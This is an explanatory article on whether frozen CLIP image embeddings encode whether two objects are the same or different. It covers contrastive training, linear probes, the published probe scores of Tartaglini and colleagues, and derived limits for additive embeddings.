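# Do Frozen Contrastive Image-Text Embeddings Encode Whether Two Objects Are the Same or Different?

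## What does it mean for an embedding to encode "same" or "different"?

A contrastive image-text model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors (lists of numbers, usually several hundred long). The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder turns any picture into one such vector, called an embedding, which people use to search, sort and classify pictures, often without changing the encoder. An embedding is frozen when the encoder's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after the original training.

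Contrastive image-text embeddings encode a good deal about what an image contains, but it is less clear how much they encode about how those things relate. Sameness is perhaps the simplest such relation. In the same-different task, an image shows two objects, and the task is to decide whether they are the same. In 2023, researchers trained a very simple classifier to do this from frozen CLIP embeddings. It scored well on new objects of the kind in its training set but mostly fell to chance on other kinds. The meaning of that result depends on how the encoder makes the embedding and what such a classifier can do with it.

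### Contrastive training

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs. The image encoder produces a vector for every image and the text encoder a vector for every text, and a last step scales them all to length 1. Write uᵢ for the vector of image i and vⱼ for the vector of text j. Their similarity is the dot product uᵢ·vⱼ, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Of the N² possible pairings in the batch only N are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairings and lowers that of the others by minimising the loss

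L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s uᵢ·vⱼ) ) + log( exp(s uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s uⱼ·vᵢ) ) ]

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text for image i, out of all N texts. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the right image for text i. The factor s is a positive learned scale that started at 1/0.07 (about 14) and was capped at 100. Suppose a batch holds two pairs, and an image has similarity 0.3 with its own text and 0.2 with the other. The left-hand fraction is about 0.81 at the starting scale and above 0.9999 at the maximum, so a small difference in angle can be enough for the model to strongly favor the right text. CLIP's actual batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong texts.

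The contrastive loss has no term for sameness. Encoding that two objects match lowers the loss only when it helps to pick out the right caption, and an easier cue is often enough. For example, an encoder needs different vectors for pictures of "two identical mugs" and "a mug and a bowl", but it can tell them apart by detecting the bowl alone. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, hypothesize that captions with words such as "same", "different" or "two of" may have taught CLIP something about the relation.

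### From patches to one vector

One of CLIP's two image encoder designs, the Vision Transformer, cuts the image into square patches. In ViT-B/16, each patch is 16 pixels wide, so a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch starts as a vector that depends only on its own pixels and position. In each layer, an operation called attention then adds a weighted mix of the other vectors to each one, which spreads information across the image. The encoder's vectors for separate regions are called patch features.

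Pooling combines the patch features into one vector. The Vision Transformer does this with an extra vector, the class token, which takes part in the attention from the start and whose final value represents the whole image. The other design, a convolutional network, slides small filters over the image. Radford and colleagues added a single attention layer at the end of this network, which takes a weighted average of the regional vectors.

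One more step follows. A matrix W maps the pooled vector x into the space that images and texts share, and the result is then scaled to length 1. Radford and colleagues ran their own tests of the representation on x, before that step, while comparison with captions uses the vector after it. For a linear classifier the earlier vector can only be the richer one: a weighted sum of the coordinates of Wx, w·(Wx), equals (Wᵀw)·x, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. (Scaling to length 1 complicates this slightly, because it divides each image's vector by a different number.)

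If the encoder compares the two objects, it must do so before pooling is complete, and the single vector must retain the result. Otherwise, the embedding holds at best a mixture of two separate descriptions.

### The linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates and compares it with a threshold. For a frozen embedding z, it outputs "same" if w·z + b is above 0 and "different" otherwise, where w contains the weights and −b is the threshold. For example, if z = (0.5, −0.2), w = (2, 1) and b = −0.5, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the output is "same".

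Training sets the weights w and the number b from labelled examples while the encoder stays fixed. A probe on ViT-B/16's 512-coordinate embedding has 513 parameters, compared with about 86 million in the encoder. The usual method is logistic regression, which treats 1/(1 + exp(−(w·z + b))) as the probability of "same" and fits w and b to make the correct labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights.

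The main alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further on the task and so changes its weights. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy, but Radford and colleagues preferred linear classifiers for judging CLIP's representations, because fine-tuning adapts the representation to each dataset and can hide what the original training failed to learn. A probe on frozen embeddings tests the encoder as it was before any training on the task.

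### Accuracy, chance and AUC

Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right. Tartaglini and colleagues tested on sets of 6,400 images, half "same" and half "different", so a classifier with 5,120 right answers has an accuracy of 80%. Chance level in a balanced test like this is 50%, which a classifier can score by answering "same" every time or, on average, by guessing at random. If nine images in ten were "different", a classifier could score 90% without using the images, by always answering "different".

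The choice of objects in the test images also matters. Tartaglini and colleagues split the 1,600 objects in each of their datasets into 1,200 for training, 300 for validation (choosing settings) and 100 for testing, with no overlap. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on unseen objects of the same kind as the training objects, such as new handwritten characters after training on handwritten characters. Cross-dataset accuracy is accuracy on a dataset built from another kind of object, such as photographs, with no further training.

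Accuracy depends on the threshold, and a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another. *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (Puebla and Bowers, 2022) therefore reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen "same" image scores above a randomly chosen "different" one. Suppose two "same" images score 0.9 and 0.6, and two "different" images score 0.7 and 0.2. The "same" image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

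A classifier can have a perfect AUC but only chance accuracy. If the "same" images score 3 and 4 and the "different" images score 1 and 2, a classifier with its threshold at 0 labels all four "same". Its accuracy is 50%, but its AUC is 1 because both "same" images score higher than both "different" ones.

### Which sameness?

Sameness depends on how two objects compare, unlike a category such as "dog", which depends on what one object looks like. A blue triangle can appear with another blue triangle in a "same" image or with a red circle in a "different" image, so the appearance of one object doesn't determine the label. Matthew Ricci, then a researcher at Brown University, described same-different relations to Quanta Magazine (2021) as the simplest question about an image that "has nothing to do with its features".

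Tong and Pehlevan (2025) formalize this in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*. The input is a pair of symbols s₁ and s₂, each a vector, and the label is 1 if s₁ = s₂ and 0 if not. A network learns from a limited set of symbols and is always tested on new ones. Learning the category "dog" need not help a classifier with teapots, but the rule s₁ = s₂ applies to any pair, so a classifier that has learned it should be right about objects it has never seen.

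Researchers have defined "same" for images in several ways. Tartaglini and colleagues count two objects as the same if they match pixel for pixel, wherever they are in the image. They note that one could instead define sameness by category, so that two different pictures of the same species of parrot would count as the same. An intermediate definition would count two views of one object as the same even if a change in pose or lighting alters the pixels. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) used objects with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and counted two objects as the same if they matched in both.

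The definition of "different" affects the difficulty just as much. In the coloured-shapes dataset of Tartaglini and colleagues, two different objects differ in colour, texture and shape, so comparing colour alone would be enough. Lepori and colleagues included pairs that differ in only one property, so a model would have to compare more than colour.

Even pixel-level sameness is less simple than it sounds for a Vision Transformer, because where the patch grid cuts through an object depends on the object's position. With patches 16 pixels wide, there are 256 possible alignments, so two identical objects in random positions are cut the same way in only about one in 256 images. In the rest, the encoder starts from patches whose contents do not match one to one. Lepori and colleagues avoided most of this problem by keeping each object inside a single patch or a block of four patches.

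### The task in machine vision before 2023

Much of the work on this question goes back to the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems. Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) gave them to people and computer programs in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*. Each problem divides black-and-white images of random closed outlines into two groups by a hidden rule. In problem 1, the rule is whether two outlines are identical apart from position; in problem 21, the copy may also be rotated and rescaled. Twenty people tried all the problems and, when they found a rule, needed about six examples on average. The better of the two learning programs performed at chance after 10 examples per group. After 10,000 per group, its error rate was below 10% on 11 of the 23 problems, partly because it used statistical cues that had little to do with the rule.

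Convolutional networks then overtook older programs at recognising objects, but they still had trouble with sameness. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine networks on each SVRT problem, with a million images per problem. The networks learned many of the spatial rules, such as whether one shape lies between two others, but did uniformly worse on the rules about sameness. In a shorter paper, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) report that on problem 20, where one shape mirrors the other, people needed about six examples, while the best network was not much above chance after a million.

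SVRT problems differ in how their images look as well as in their rules, so Kim and colleagues also built a set that used the same images for both kinds of question. Each image showed small square bit patterns on a blank background. The network was trained to determine either whether two patterns were identical or whether they lay side by side or one above the other. It learned the spatial question immediately and almost perfectly at every setting. But more than half the training runs on the sameness question stayed at chance when the area in which the patterns could lie was wider than 60 pixels. Making the patterns larger did not impair learning, although larger patterns allow far more distinct objects.

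From this, Kim and colleagues inferred that the networks were learning "subtraction templates", filters that detect a match between two particular places in the image by subtracting one from the other. Each filter works for any object but only for one arrangement, and a larger image allows many more arrangements. When they fed each object to the network through a separate channel, the difficulty vanished. They took this to mean that the networks had trouble keeping the two objects apart but could easily compare them.

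Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, objected that these networks were small, with at most six convolutional layers. The 50-layer ResNet-50 did learn the task. Puebla and Bowers replied that the test images in such experiments came from the same program as the training images, and wrote nine new programs that kept the rule of problem 1 but changed how the shapes looked. They fine-tuned all the layers of ResNets pretrained on photographs or sketches, using the original outlines, so the encoder was not frozen.

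Every version had an AUC above 0.9 on new images from the original program. The best ResNet-50 version also did well on polygons in a similar style. But its AUC was 0.7 or lower when the outlines were randomly coloured or filled with solid black, or when the objects were arrows or angular lines. Training on nine of the ten datasets generally improved results on the tenth, but all the models still did poorly on the angular lines.

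Puebla and Bowers concluded that same-different relations were beyond the deep convolutional networks of the time. That conclusion has not held up for neural networks in general. Tartaglini and colleagues found that a fine-tuned CLIP Vision Transformer transferred almost perfectly across their own four datasets, and *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that even convolutional networks can learn the relation when they are trained on many tasks in order to learn new ones. Puebla and Bowers's testing method has held up better, and it exposed the weakness of the probes on frozen CLIP embeddings.

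### Present, readable, and read for the right reason

"The embedding encodes sameness" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

In one sense, an embedding encodes "same" or "different" if some function, however complicated, maps it to the right answer. This condition is almost trivial, because if every image has its own vector, a lookup table can map each vector to the right answer, as it could for any other fact about the pixels. The claim is informative only if a classifier of reasonable size can learn the function from examples and apply it to new images.

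It can mean that a linear probe can read the information, so that one fixed choice of w and b gives the right answer for most images in a stated collection. The collection has to be stated because one choice might work for photographs and another for line drawings, with none that works for both. The images also have to be new to the probe, because a probe with 512 coordinates can fit any labels on 513 images unless all their embeddings lie in one hyperplane. If the probe fails, the embedding may still contain the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

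Saying that an embedding encodes "same" or "different" can also mean that the probe responds to the relation itself, and its score rises because the two objects match. The probe might instead use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the relation. For example, an image of two different brightly coloured objects tends to contain more colours than an image of two identical ones. A probe that has in effect learned to count colours could do well on new coloured objects but would be useless on black outlines.

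We can't distinguish these last two cases by in-distribution accuracy, since the shortcut works there too. Lepori and colleagues make the broader point that very different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Cross-dataset accuracy is a harder test, and Tartaglini and colleagues treat success on it as much stronger evidence of a real abstract relation. Failure is harder to interpret, because a probe that still ranks "same" images above "different" ones can score 50% if its threshold is in the wrong place.

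## What did probes on frozen CLIP embeddings score?

Tartaglini and colleagues first posted their paper, which is mostly about fine-tuned encoders, in October 2023. In an appendix, they used probes to check how much useful information CLIP's original training had already supplied. They trained a linear probe on frozen embeddings of images from each of four datasets and tested each probe on all four, using two of CLIP's image encoders, the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional ResNet-50.

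The ViT-B/16 probes classified between 82% and 100% of images correctly when the objects were new but of the same kind as in training. On other kinds of objects, ten of their twelve scores were below 59%. The ResNet-50 probes did worse on new objects of the same kind and hardly transferred to other kinds. A later version of the paper repeats both sets of scores.

### The four datasets

Each dataset has its own kind of object.

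- The squiggles are random closed outlines like those in Fleuret and colleagues' test, but with thicker lines.
- The characters are handwritten letters and symbols from Omniglot, a collection that covers 50 alphabets.
- The shapes are coloured and textured, and have only 16 different outlines between them.
- The photographs show real objects without their surroundings, and come from a 2008 study of human visual memory.

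Squiggles and characters have no colour or texture, so two of them can differ only in their lines. Two different shapes or photographs usually differ in several ways.

Each image is 224 by 224 pixels and shows two objects on a white background. Each object fits in a 64-by-64-pixel square, so the two squares cover about 16% of the image. In a "same" image, the two objects match pixel for pixel. Object positions are random, and Tartaglini and colleagues report on the order of 100 million possible arrangements, so a probe can't do well by memorising where matching objects tend to lie.

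The training, validation and test sets each contain 6,400 images. The test images use only 100 objects, which gives 100 possible "same" pairs and 4,950 possible "different" pairs. Each test object therefore appears in an average of 32 of the 3,200 "same" images, in various positions. A probe that got all 32 wrong for one object would lose half a percentage point of accuracy, so the test is somewhat less precise than one with 6,400 unrelated images.

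### The scores

These are the accuracies, in percent, of the probes on frozen CLIP ViT-B/16 embeddings:

| Trained on | Tested on squiggles | Tested on characters | Tested on shapes | Tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 81.9 | 51.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| Characters | 50.0 | 94.4 | 53.1 | 58.5 |
| Shapes | 50.0 | 50.0 | 99.9 | 90.4 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 50.1 | 70.6 | 100 |

And these are the accuracies on frozen CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings:

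| Trained on | Tested on squiggles | Tested on characters | Tested on shapes | Tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 62.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Characters | 50.0 | 72.7 | 50.1 | 49.8 |
| Shapes | 50.0 | 50.0 | 85.6 | 50.3 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 85.6 |

Each row is for one training dataset. The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives in-distribution accuracy, and all other cells give cross-dataset accuracy.

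The shapes row for ViT-B/16 gives the results for a probe trained on 6,400 images of coloured shapes. The probe correctly classified about 6,394 of the 6,400 test images of new shapes. With the same weights and threshold, it also correctly classified about 5,786 of the 6,400 test images of photographs, although its training set contained no photographs. On squiggles and characters it was at chance, with about 3,200 correct answers on each.

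Some of the other scores are slightly above 50%. If the test images were independent, random guessing would score between 48.8% and 51.2% about 95% of the time. The squiggles probe's 51.1% on characters is within that range, but its 55.8% on shapes and the characters probe's 58.5% on photographs are well above it and probably reflect a weak signal that carries over. Even so, a score of 58.5% is only 544 more correct answers out of 6,400 than guessing would give on average.

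The weak transfer also occurred in only one direction. ViT-B/16 probes trained on squiggles or characters averaged 55.0% on shapes and photographs, while those trained on shapes or photographs averaged 50.0% on squiggles and characters. With either encoder, no probe trained on another dataset did better than chance on squiggles.

Transfer was substantial only between shapes and photographs, and there too it was lopsided. The probe trained on shapes scored 90.4% on photographs, but the probe trained on photographs scored 70.6% on shapes. The photographs probe made almost no mistakes on new photographs, so the lower figure isn't due to a generally weak probe. If both probes had learned the same measure of sameness, and one threshold suited both datasets, they should have done about equally well on each. What they learned evidently overlaps but isn't identical. The overlap may depend on colour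 or texture, which these two datasets share and the other two lack.

For ResNet-50, eleven of the twelve cross-dataset scores are within half a point of 50%, and the other is 52.5%, from the probe trained on photographs and tested on shapes. In-distribution accuracy is also 14 to 22 points lower than for ViT-B/16, depending on the dataset. Both encoders learned from the same captions, so a difference in captions can't explain the gap. ResNet-50's embedding has 1,024 coordinates and ViT-B/16's has 512, so the gap isn't due to ResNet-50's probe having too few weights either. The encoders differ in both size and design. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that design matters in their fine-tuned models because a Vision Transformer can compare any two patches from its first layer on, while a convolutional network can compare distant parts of the image only in its deeper layers. The same might be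 true of the frozen encoders, but the probe scores alone aren't enough to tell.

### How close together the embeddings are

Tartaglini and colleagues also measured how similar the frozen embeddings within each dataset are. They averaged the cosine similarity over every pair of training images, about 20 million pairs per dataset. An average of 1 would mean that all the embeddings point in the same direction.

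| Dataset | Average similarity, ViT-B/16 | Probe accuracy, ViT-B/16 (%) | Average similarity, ResNet-50 | Probe accuracy, ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 0.940 | 81.9 | 0.929 | 62.4 |
| Characters | 0.889 | 94.4 | 0.881 | 72.7 |
| Shapes | 0.861 | 99.9 | 0.855 | 85.6 |
| Photographs | 0.805 | 100 | 0.788 | 85.6 |

In-distribution accuracy tends to be lower when the embeddings are closer together. A typical caption would hardly distinguish one pair of squiggles from another, so CLIP's encoder plausibly gives all such images nearly the same vector.

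A linear probe can still separate embeddings that are close together if "same" and "different" images differ consistently along some direction, because it can use large weights to magnify a small difference. A penalty on large weights, or early stopping, would make this harder. There are only four datasets, and they also differ in colour, texture and the variety of their objects, so the pattern can't establish what makes squiggles difficult.

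### How Tartaglini and colleagues interpret the scores

Tartaglini and colleagues report that probes on the frozen embeddings were rather accurate on new objects from the training dataset. As in their main experiments, the datasets with colour and texture were easier than the two that depend on shape.

They found the failure to transfer between squiggles and characters "odd". In both datasets the right answer depends on shape alone, so a probe that had learned to compare shapes on one should do reasonably well on the other. The ViT-B/16 probes scored 51.1% from squiggles to characters and 50.0% in the opposite direction. They inferred that the probes must be using some other signal to separate "same" from "different" images in these datasets, but didn't suggest what it is.

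That inference is reasonable because it fits the in-distribution scores. A signal specific to squiggles would help with new squiggles but not with characters. The inference isn't certain, though, because it assumes that a probe that responded to matching shapes would have kept a suitable threshold on the second dataset, and accuracy alone can't confirm that.

The squiggles probe's failure to transfer also surprised them because the ViT-B/16 encoder that they fine-tuned on squiggles had transferred so well.

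Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret the same probes more favourably, as support for their hypothesis that captions taught CLIP something about sameness. The high in-distribution scores are compatible with this hypothesis, but they could also come from the unidentified signal described in the appendix. One would not expect the general use of the word "same" to teach an encoder a signal that works only within one dataset. Crediting the captions would also require knowing how well the probe does on an encoder trained without them.

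### What the experiment leaves open

The paper fine-tunes a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs without captions, but its probe tables cover only the CLIP versions. If a probe on the frozen ImageNet ViT-B/16 also scored close to 100% on photographs, captions would be unnecessary for that result. If it scored 60%, it would be much more plausible that captions are responsible, although CLIP's larger and more varied training set could also explain the difference.

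A frozen encoder with random weights would be another useful baseline. Even random filters preserve some information about the colours and the amount of ink in an image. If a probe on such an encoder scored high, it would mean that the task needs little from pretraining. Tartaglini and colleagues trained randomly initialised encoders on the task, but reported no probes on them before training.

The probe tables also give only accuracy, not AUC. The two measures can differ widely. In the same paper, a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on shapes had an accuracy of 56.0% on characters but an AUC of 0.91. The published tables therefore don't show whether any of the frozen-embedding probes with 50% accuracy still ranked most "same" images above most "different" ones. Counts of each kind of error would also help, by showing whether a probe gave one answer for nearly every image.

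The main results for fine-tuned encoders are medians over five training runs, but the probe tables give scores for the "best" linear probe on each dataset. Tartaglini and colleagues do not explain how they chose the best probe or how many they tried. Choosing by validation accuracy, which is standard practice, would inflate the test scores little, while choosing by test accuracy would inflate them more. Either rule could also affect transfer, because the probe that does best on new squiggles may rely most on a quirk of squiggles, and a slightly less accurate probe might have done better on characters.

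The tables don't show the spread across runs either. Among the CLIP ViT-B/16 encoders fine-tuned on squiggles, one run in five did much worse than the rest on all three other datasets, although the runs differed only in the order of the training images. A linear probe should be less sensitive to image order, because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and long enough training will approach it in any order. But the description of the probes doesn't give a learning rate, a penalty or a stopping rule, so it is unclear how close they came to that solution. Unfinished training could partly explain the low ResNet-50 score of 62.4% on squiggles, in which case a fully trained linear probe would score higher.

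It is also unclear which vector the probes received. Tartaglini and colleagues describe it as the fixed embedding from the encoder's "backbone", which usually means the network without its final task-specific layer. For ViT-B/16, this could be the 768-coordinate pooled vector or the 512-coordinate vector that CLIP compares with captions. If the probes used the shorter vector, the longer one might have given higher scores, because converting it to the shorter one can discard information.

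Tartaglini and colleagues report no probe scores for several of the tests they ran on fine-tuned encoders. These tests used grey versions of the shapes and photographs, some with the texture left in and some filled with a single grey; Puebla and Bowers's nine datasets, which they tried on two encoders; and, in the later version of the paper, realistic images of 3D objects. Probe scores on the grey versions would have been especially informative about the transfer from shapes to photographs, because if that 90.4% fell to chance without colour, colour would be the obvious explanation.

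### Newer encoders

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment on a newer encoder, including SigLIP 2 (Google's contrastive image-text model), DINOv3 (Meta's image encoder, which learns without captions) and the later CLIP models. The follow-up by Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues examined Vision Transformers after fine-tuning on the task. The evidence on frozen embeddings therefore still comes from one team, two of the original CLIP encoders and one collection of test images.

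Several recent studies test a related but different ability. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) describes IsSameObject probes, which take the features of two patches and predict whether both patches belong to one object. This differs from the same-different task in two ways. If an image shows two identical mugs, the correct answer for a patch from each mug is "different objects", while the correct answer in the same-different task is "same". The probe also receives the two patches separately, so it doesn't have to find both in a single embedding. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) uses this kind of probe on everyday scenes, and the same two differences apply.

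*Sophon* (2026) offers a closer parallel to the missing caption-free comparison, but it tests spatial direction, such as whether one object is to the left or right of another. Linear probes reached about 85% on frozen features from both DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and the first SigLIP, matching the best result for CLIP. Training with captions therefore gave no visible advantage for direction. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for sameness, and the result could be different because sameness depends on what the objects look like rather than where they are.

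*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) covers many more encoders (14, all frozen), including SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and CLIP. Its tasks concern three-dimensional structure, so it can't fill the gap either, but its method would suit a replication. The researchers retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure its score when there was no real pattern to learn, and they used AUC for yes-or-no decisions. They caution that a score near the shuffled level shows only that their probes, which used averaged features, recovered little information, and that the features themselves may still contain it.

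## Can a linear probe detect sameness at all?

A linear probe can detect sameness only if the embedding contains information that depends on the two objects jointly. If the encoder just adds up a description of each object, no linear probe can score above 75% on a balanced same-different test. The probes that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on frozen CLIP ViT-B/16 embeddings beat that limit on new objects in all four datasets, so those embeddings do contain joint information. That information may be crude, however, because merely scaling an embedding to length 1 can produce it.

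The limits and the scaling example below are original deductions from the definitions, not published results.

### Adding up two objects

An additive embedding equals a constant vector plus one vector for each object, with no term that depends on the two objects jointly. The constant covers whatever all the images have in common, such as a white background. If c is the constant and u(a) is the vector for object a, an image of objects a and b has the embedding

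z(a, b) = c + u(a) + u(b)

A linear probe with weights w and threshold −t then gives the image the score

score(a, b) = k + g(a) + g(b)

where g(a) = w·u(a) is the single number that object a contributes, and k = w·c + t is the same for every image. The probe answers "same" if the score is above 0.

An image of two copies of a scores k + 2g(a), and an image of two copies of b scores k + 2g(b). Adding these gives

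score(a, a) + score(b, b) = 2k + 2g(a) + 2g(b) = 2 · score(a, b)

The "different" image therefore always scores halfway between the two "same" images. If both "same" images score above 0, the "different" one does too, so the probe can't classify all three correctly.

Suppose a mug contributes 0.5, a bowl contributes 0.1 and k is −0.1. Two mugs score 0.9 and two bowls score 0.1, so the probe correctly classifies both pairs as the same. But a mug and a bowl score 0.5, so the probe wrongly classifies them as the same too. Lowering k to −0.7 corrects that mistake, because the mug and bowl now score −0.1, but two bowls now score −0.5 and are wrongly classified as different.

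### The best possible accuracy

With many objects, the probe can still do somewhat better than chance. To find out how much better, split k equally between the two objects, so that each contributes h(a) = g(a) + k/2 and the score is h(a) + h(b). The probe is right about two copies of a if h(a) is positive. Let p be the share of objects for which it is. The probe then gets a share p of the "same" images right, but it gets every "different" image of two positive objects wrong. With many objects, these make up a share p² of the "different" images. In the best case it gets all the others right, which requires the negative contributions to outweigh the positive ones. Its accuracy is then

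(p + 1 − p²) / 2

This reaches its maximum of 62.5% at p = 1/2. With only 100 objects, as in the test sets of Tartaglini and colleagues, the maximum is 62.6%.

Moving the threshold doesn't remove this limit, because AUC is limited too. For any three objects, an image with two copies of one scores higher than an image of the other two only if the repeated object's contribution to the score is above the average of all three. At most two of the three contributions can be above their average, so the AUC can't exceed 2/3.

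These limits assume that an object adds the same vector wherever it is. An encoder might instead describe a mug on the left differently from a mug on the right. In that case, take two fixed positions and write score(a, b) for the image with a in the first position and b in the second. Two objects now give four images, and

score(a, a) + score(b, b) = score(a, b) + score(b, a)

because each side contains each object once in each position. If the probe were right about all four images, the left side would be positive and the right side would not, which is impossible. At least one of the four is wrong. The same holds for every pair of objects and every pair of positions, so the probe gets at least a quarter of a balanced test wrong, and its accuracy is at most 75%.

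A probe can reach 75% accuracy if the positions are fixed. Suppose a mug contributes 0.5 on the left and −0.4 on the right, a bowl contributes 0.2 on the left and −0.1 on the right, and k = 0. Two mugs score 0.1, as do two bowls, so the probe correctly labels both pairs "same". A bowl on the left and a mug on the right score −0.2, which it correctly labels "different". It is wrong only when the mug is on the left and the bowl is on the right, which scores 0.4. With any number of objects, a probe of this kind can get every "same" image and half of the "different" ones right.

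In effect, this probe subtracts one object's number from the other's. The objects are the same if the difference is close to zero and different if it is far from zero in either direction. A weighted sum keeps the sign of the difference, so a single threshold can detect large positive differences or large negative ones, but not both.

All these limits assume that "same" and "different" images are equally common, that every pair of different objects is equally likely, and that positions follow the same distribution in both classes. If matching objects tended to lie closer together, for example, a probe could do better using distance alone.

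### Comparing the limits with the published scores

The experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues, with its balanced classes and random positions, meets these conditions closely enough. They used a random subset of the possible pairs, so some may be missing from the test. The missing pairs can't systematically help the probe, because it was trained on other objects, but luck could still raise its score. Even with only 100 distinct "different" pairs in the test, luck would typically change an additive embedding's accuracy by no more than about 2.5 points.

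The lowest of the four in-distribution scores for ViT-B/16 is 81.9%, on squiggles, nearly 7 points above the limit. The other three are above 94%. An additive embedding therefore explains none of these scores well, even if its object vectors depend on position.

Probes on ResNet-50 embeddings scored 85.6% on both shapes and photographs, so the embeddings contain joint information about those objects. The 62.4% score on squiggles could come from an additive embedding that ignores position, so it doesn't establish joint information. The 72.7% score on characters is too high for such an embedding but still below 75%, so it doesn't establish joint information either.

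That last case, at 72.7%, is close to 75%, however. The probe can reach 75% only if an object's contributions in the two positions nearly cancel, as the mug's 0.5 and −0.4 do. Contributions from three positions can't all cancel one another in this way, because at least two must have the same sign. With randomly placed objects, the limit is therefore somewhat below 75%, and may be below 72.7%.

### How additive CLIP embeddings are

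Direct measurements also suggest that CLIP embeddings are only approximately additive. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied frozen embeddings of computer-generated scenes with two objects. They estimated each object's vector by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. For each scene, they added the vectors of its two objects and compared the sum with the scene's actual embedding. They reported R², the share of the variation around the average embedding that these sums reproduce. Exactly additive embeddings would have an R² of 1.

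| Scenes | R², one vector per object | R², separate vectors for each position |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic coloured animals | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Simple 3D solids | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Simple flat shapes | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The sums reproduce all but 16% to 25% of the variation. Even an untrained encoder with random weights was partly additive, with an R² of 0.47 on the animals, or 0.53 with separate vectors for each position.

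R² reveals very little about sameness in these scenes. The solids come in 8 colours and 3 shapes, giving 24 objects and 576 ordered pairs, only 24 of which are identical. If the embeddings of those 24 scenes each included an extra "same" vector as long as a typical embedding's distance from the average, the signal would be very strong but would account for only about 4% of the variation. The animal scenes seem to contain no identical pairs, since their number, 7,392, is exactly the number of ordered pairs that share neither colour nor species.

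An editing experiment in the same paper is more informative. Uselis and colleagues took the embedding of a scene, subtracted the vector for one object and added the vector for a changed version of it, such as a blue cube in place of a red one. The edit succeeded if the closest real embedding was that of the intended scene. For the 3D solids and CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, edits succeeded in 100% of cases when the two original objects differed in both colour and shape, but in only 38% when they shared a colour or a shape. For the flat shapes, the figures were 99% and 14%.

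If the embeddings were exactly additive and the object vectors exactly right, sharing a colour would make no difference. Uselis and colleagues suggest that similar objects interfere with each other in the embedding. Errors in the estimated vectors may also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate identical objects from similar ones. Still, additivity seems to fail most when two objects are alike, and a same-different probe would depend on that failure.

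Embeddings look less additive under a different measure. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested whether each property of an image, such as shape, colour or position, adds its own vector. They rescaled the embeddings so that a few dominant directions couldn't inflate the result. R² was then between 0.4 and 0.6 for frozen CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The study tested properties rather than pairs of objects, so it doesn't directly test the 75% limit. But a linear probe can also use minor directions, so it may find information that the additive model misses even when R² is high, if that R² comes mainly from dominant directions.

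### What scaling to length 1 can do

The encoder can produce the joint information without comparing the objects. Even an additive embedding contains some information about sameness, because two identical object vectors point the same way and add up to a longer vector than two different ones. A linear probe can't compute length, which depends on the squares of the coordinates. But CLIP's last step divides each embedding by its length, which can turn the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect.

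Suppose the constant part has length 1 and every object vector has length 0.5. Let the vectors for different objects be orthogonal (at right angles) to each other and to the constant part. The two kinds of image then differ as follows:

- For two identical objects, the object vectors add up to a vector of length 1. The whole embedding has length √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.414, and after scaling, the part along the constant direction is 1/1.414 ≈ 0.707.
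- For two different objects, the whole embedding has length √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 1.225, and the part along the constant direction is 1/1.225 ≈ 0.816.

A probe that uses only the component along the constant direction, with a threshold of 0.76, classifies every pair correctly. It also works for objects outside its training data, provided their vectors have the same length and are at right angles in the same way. Before scaling, that component was exactly 1 whether the objects were the same or different, and no linear probe could have exceeded the limits above.

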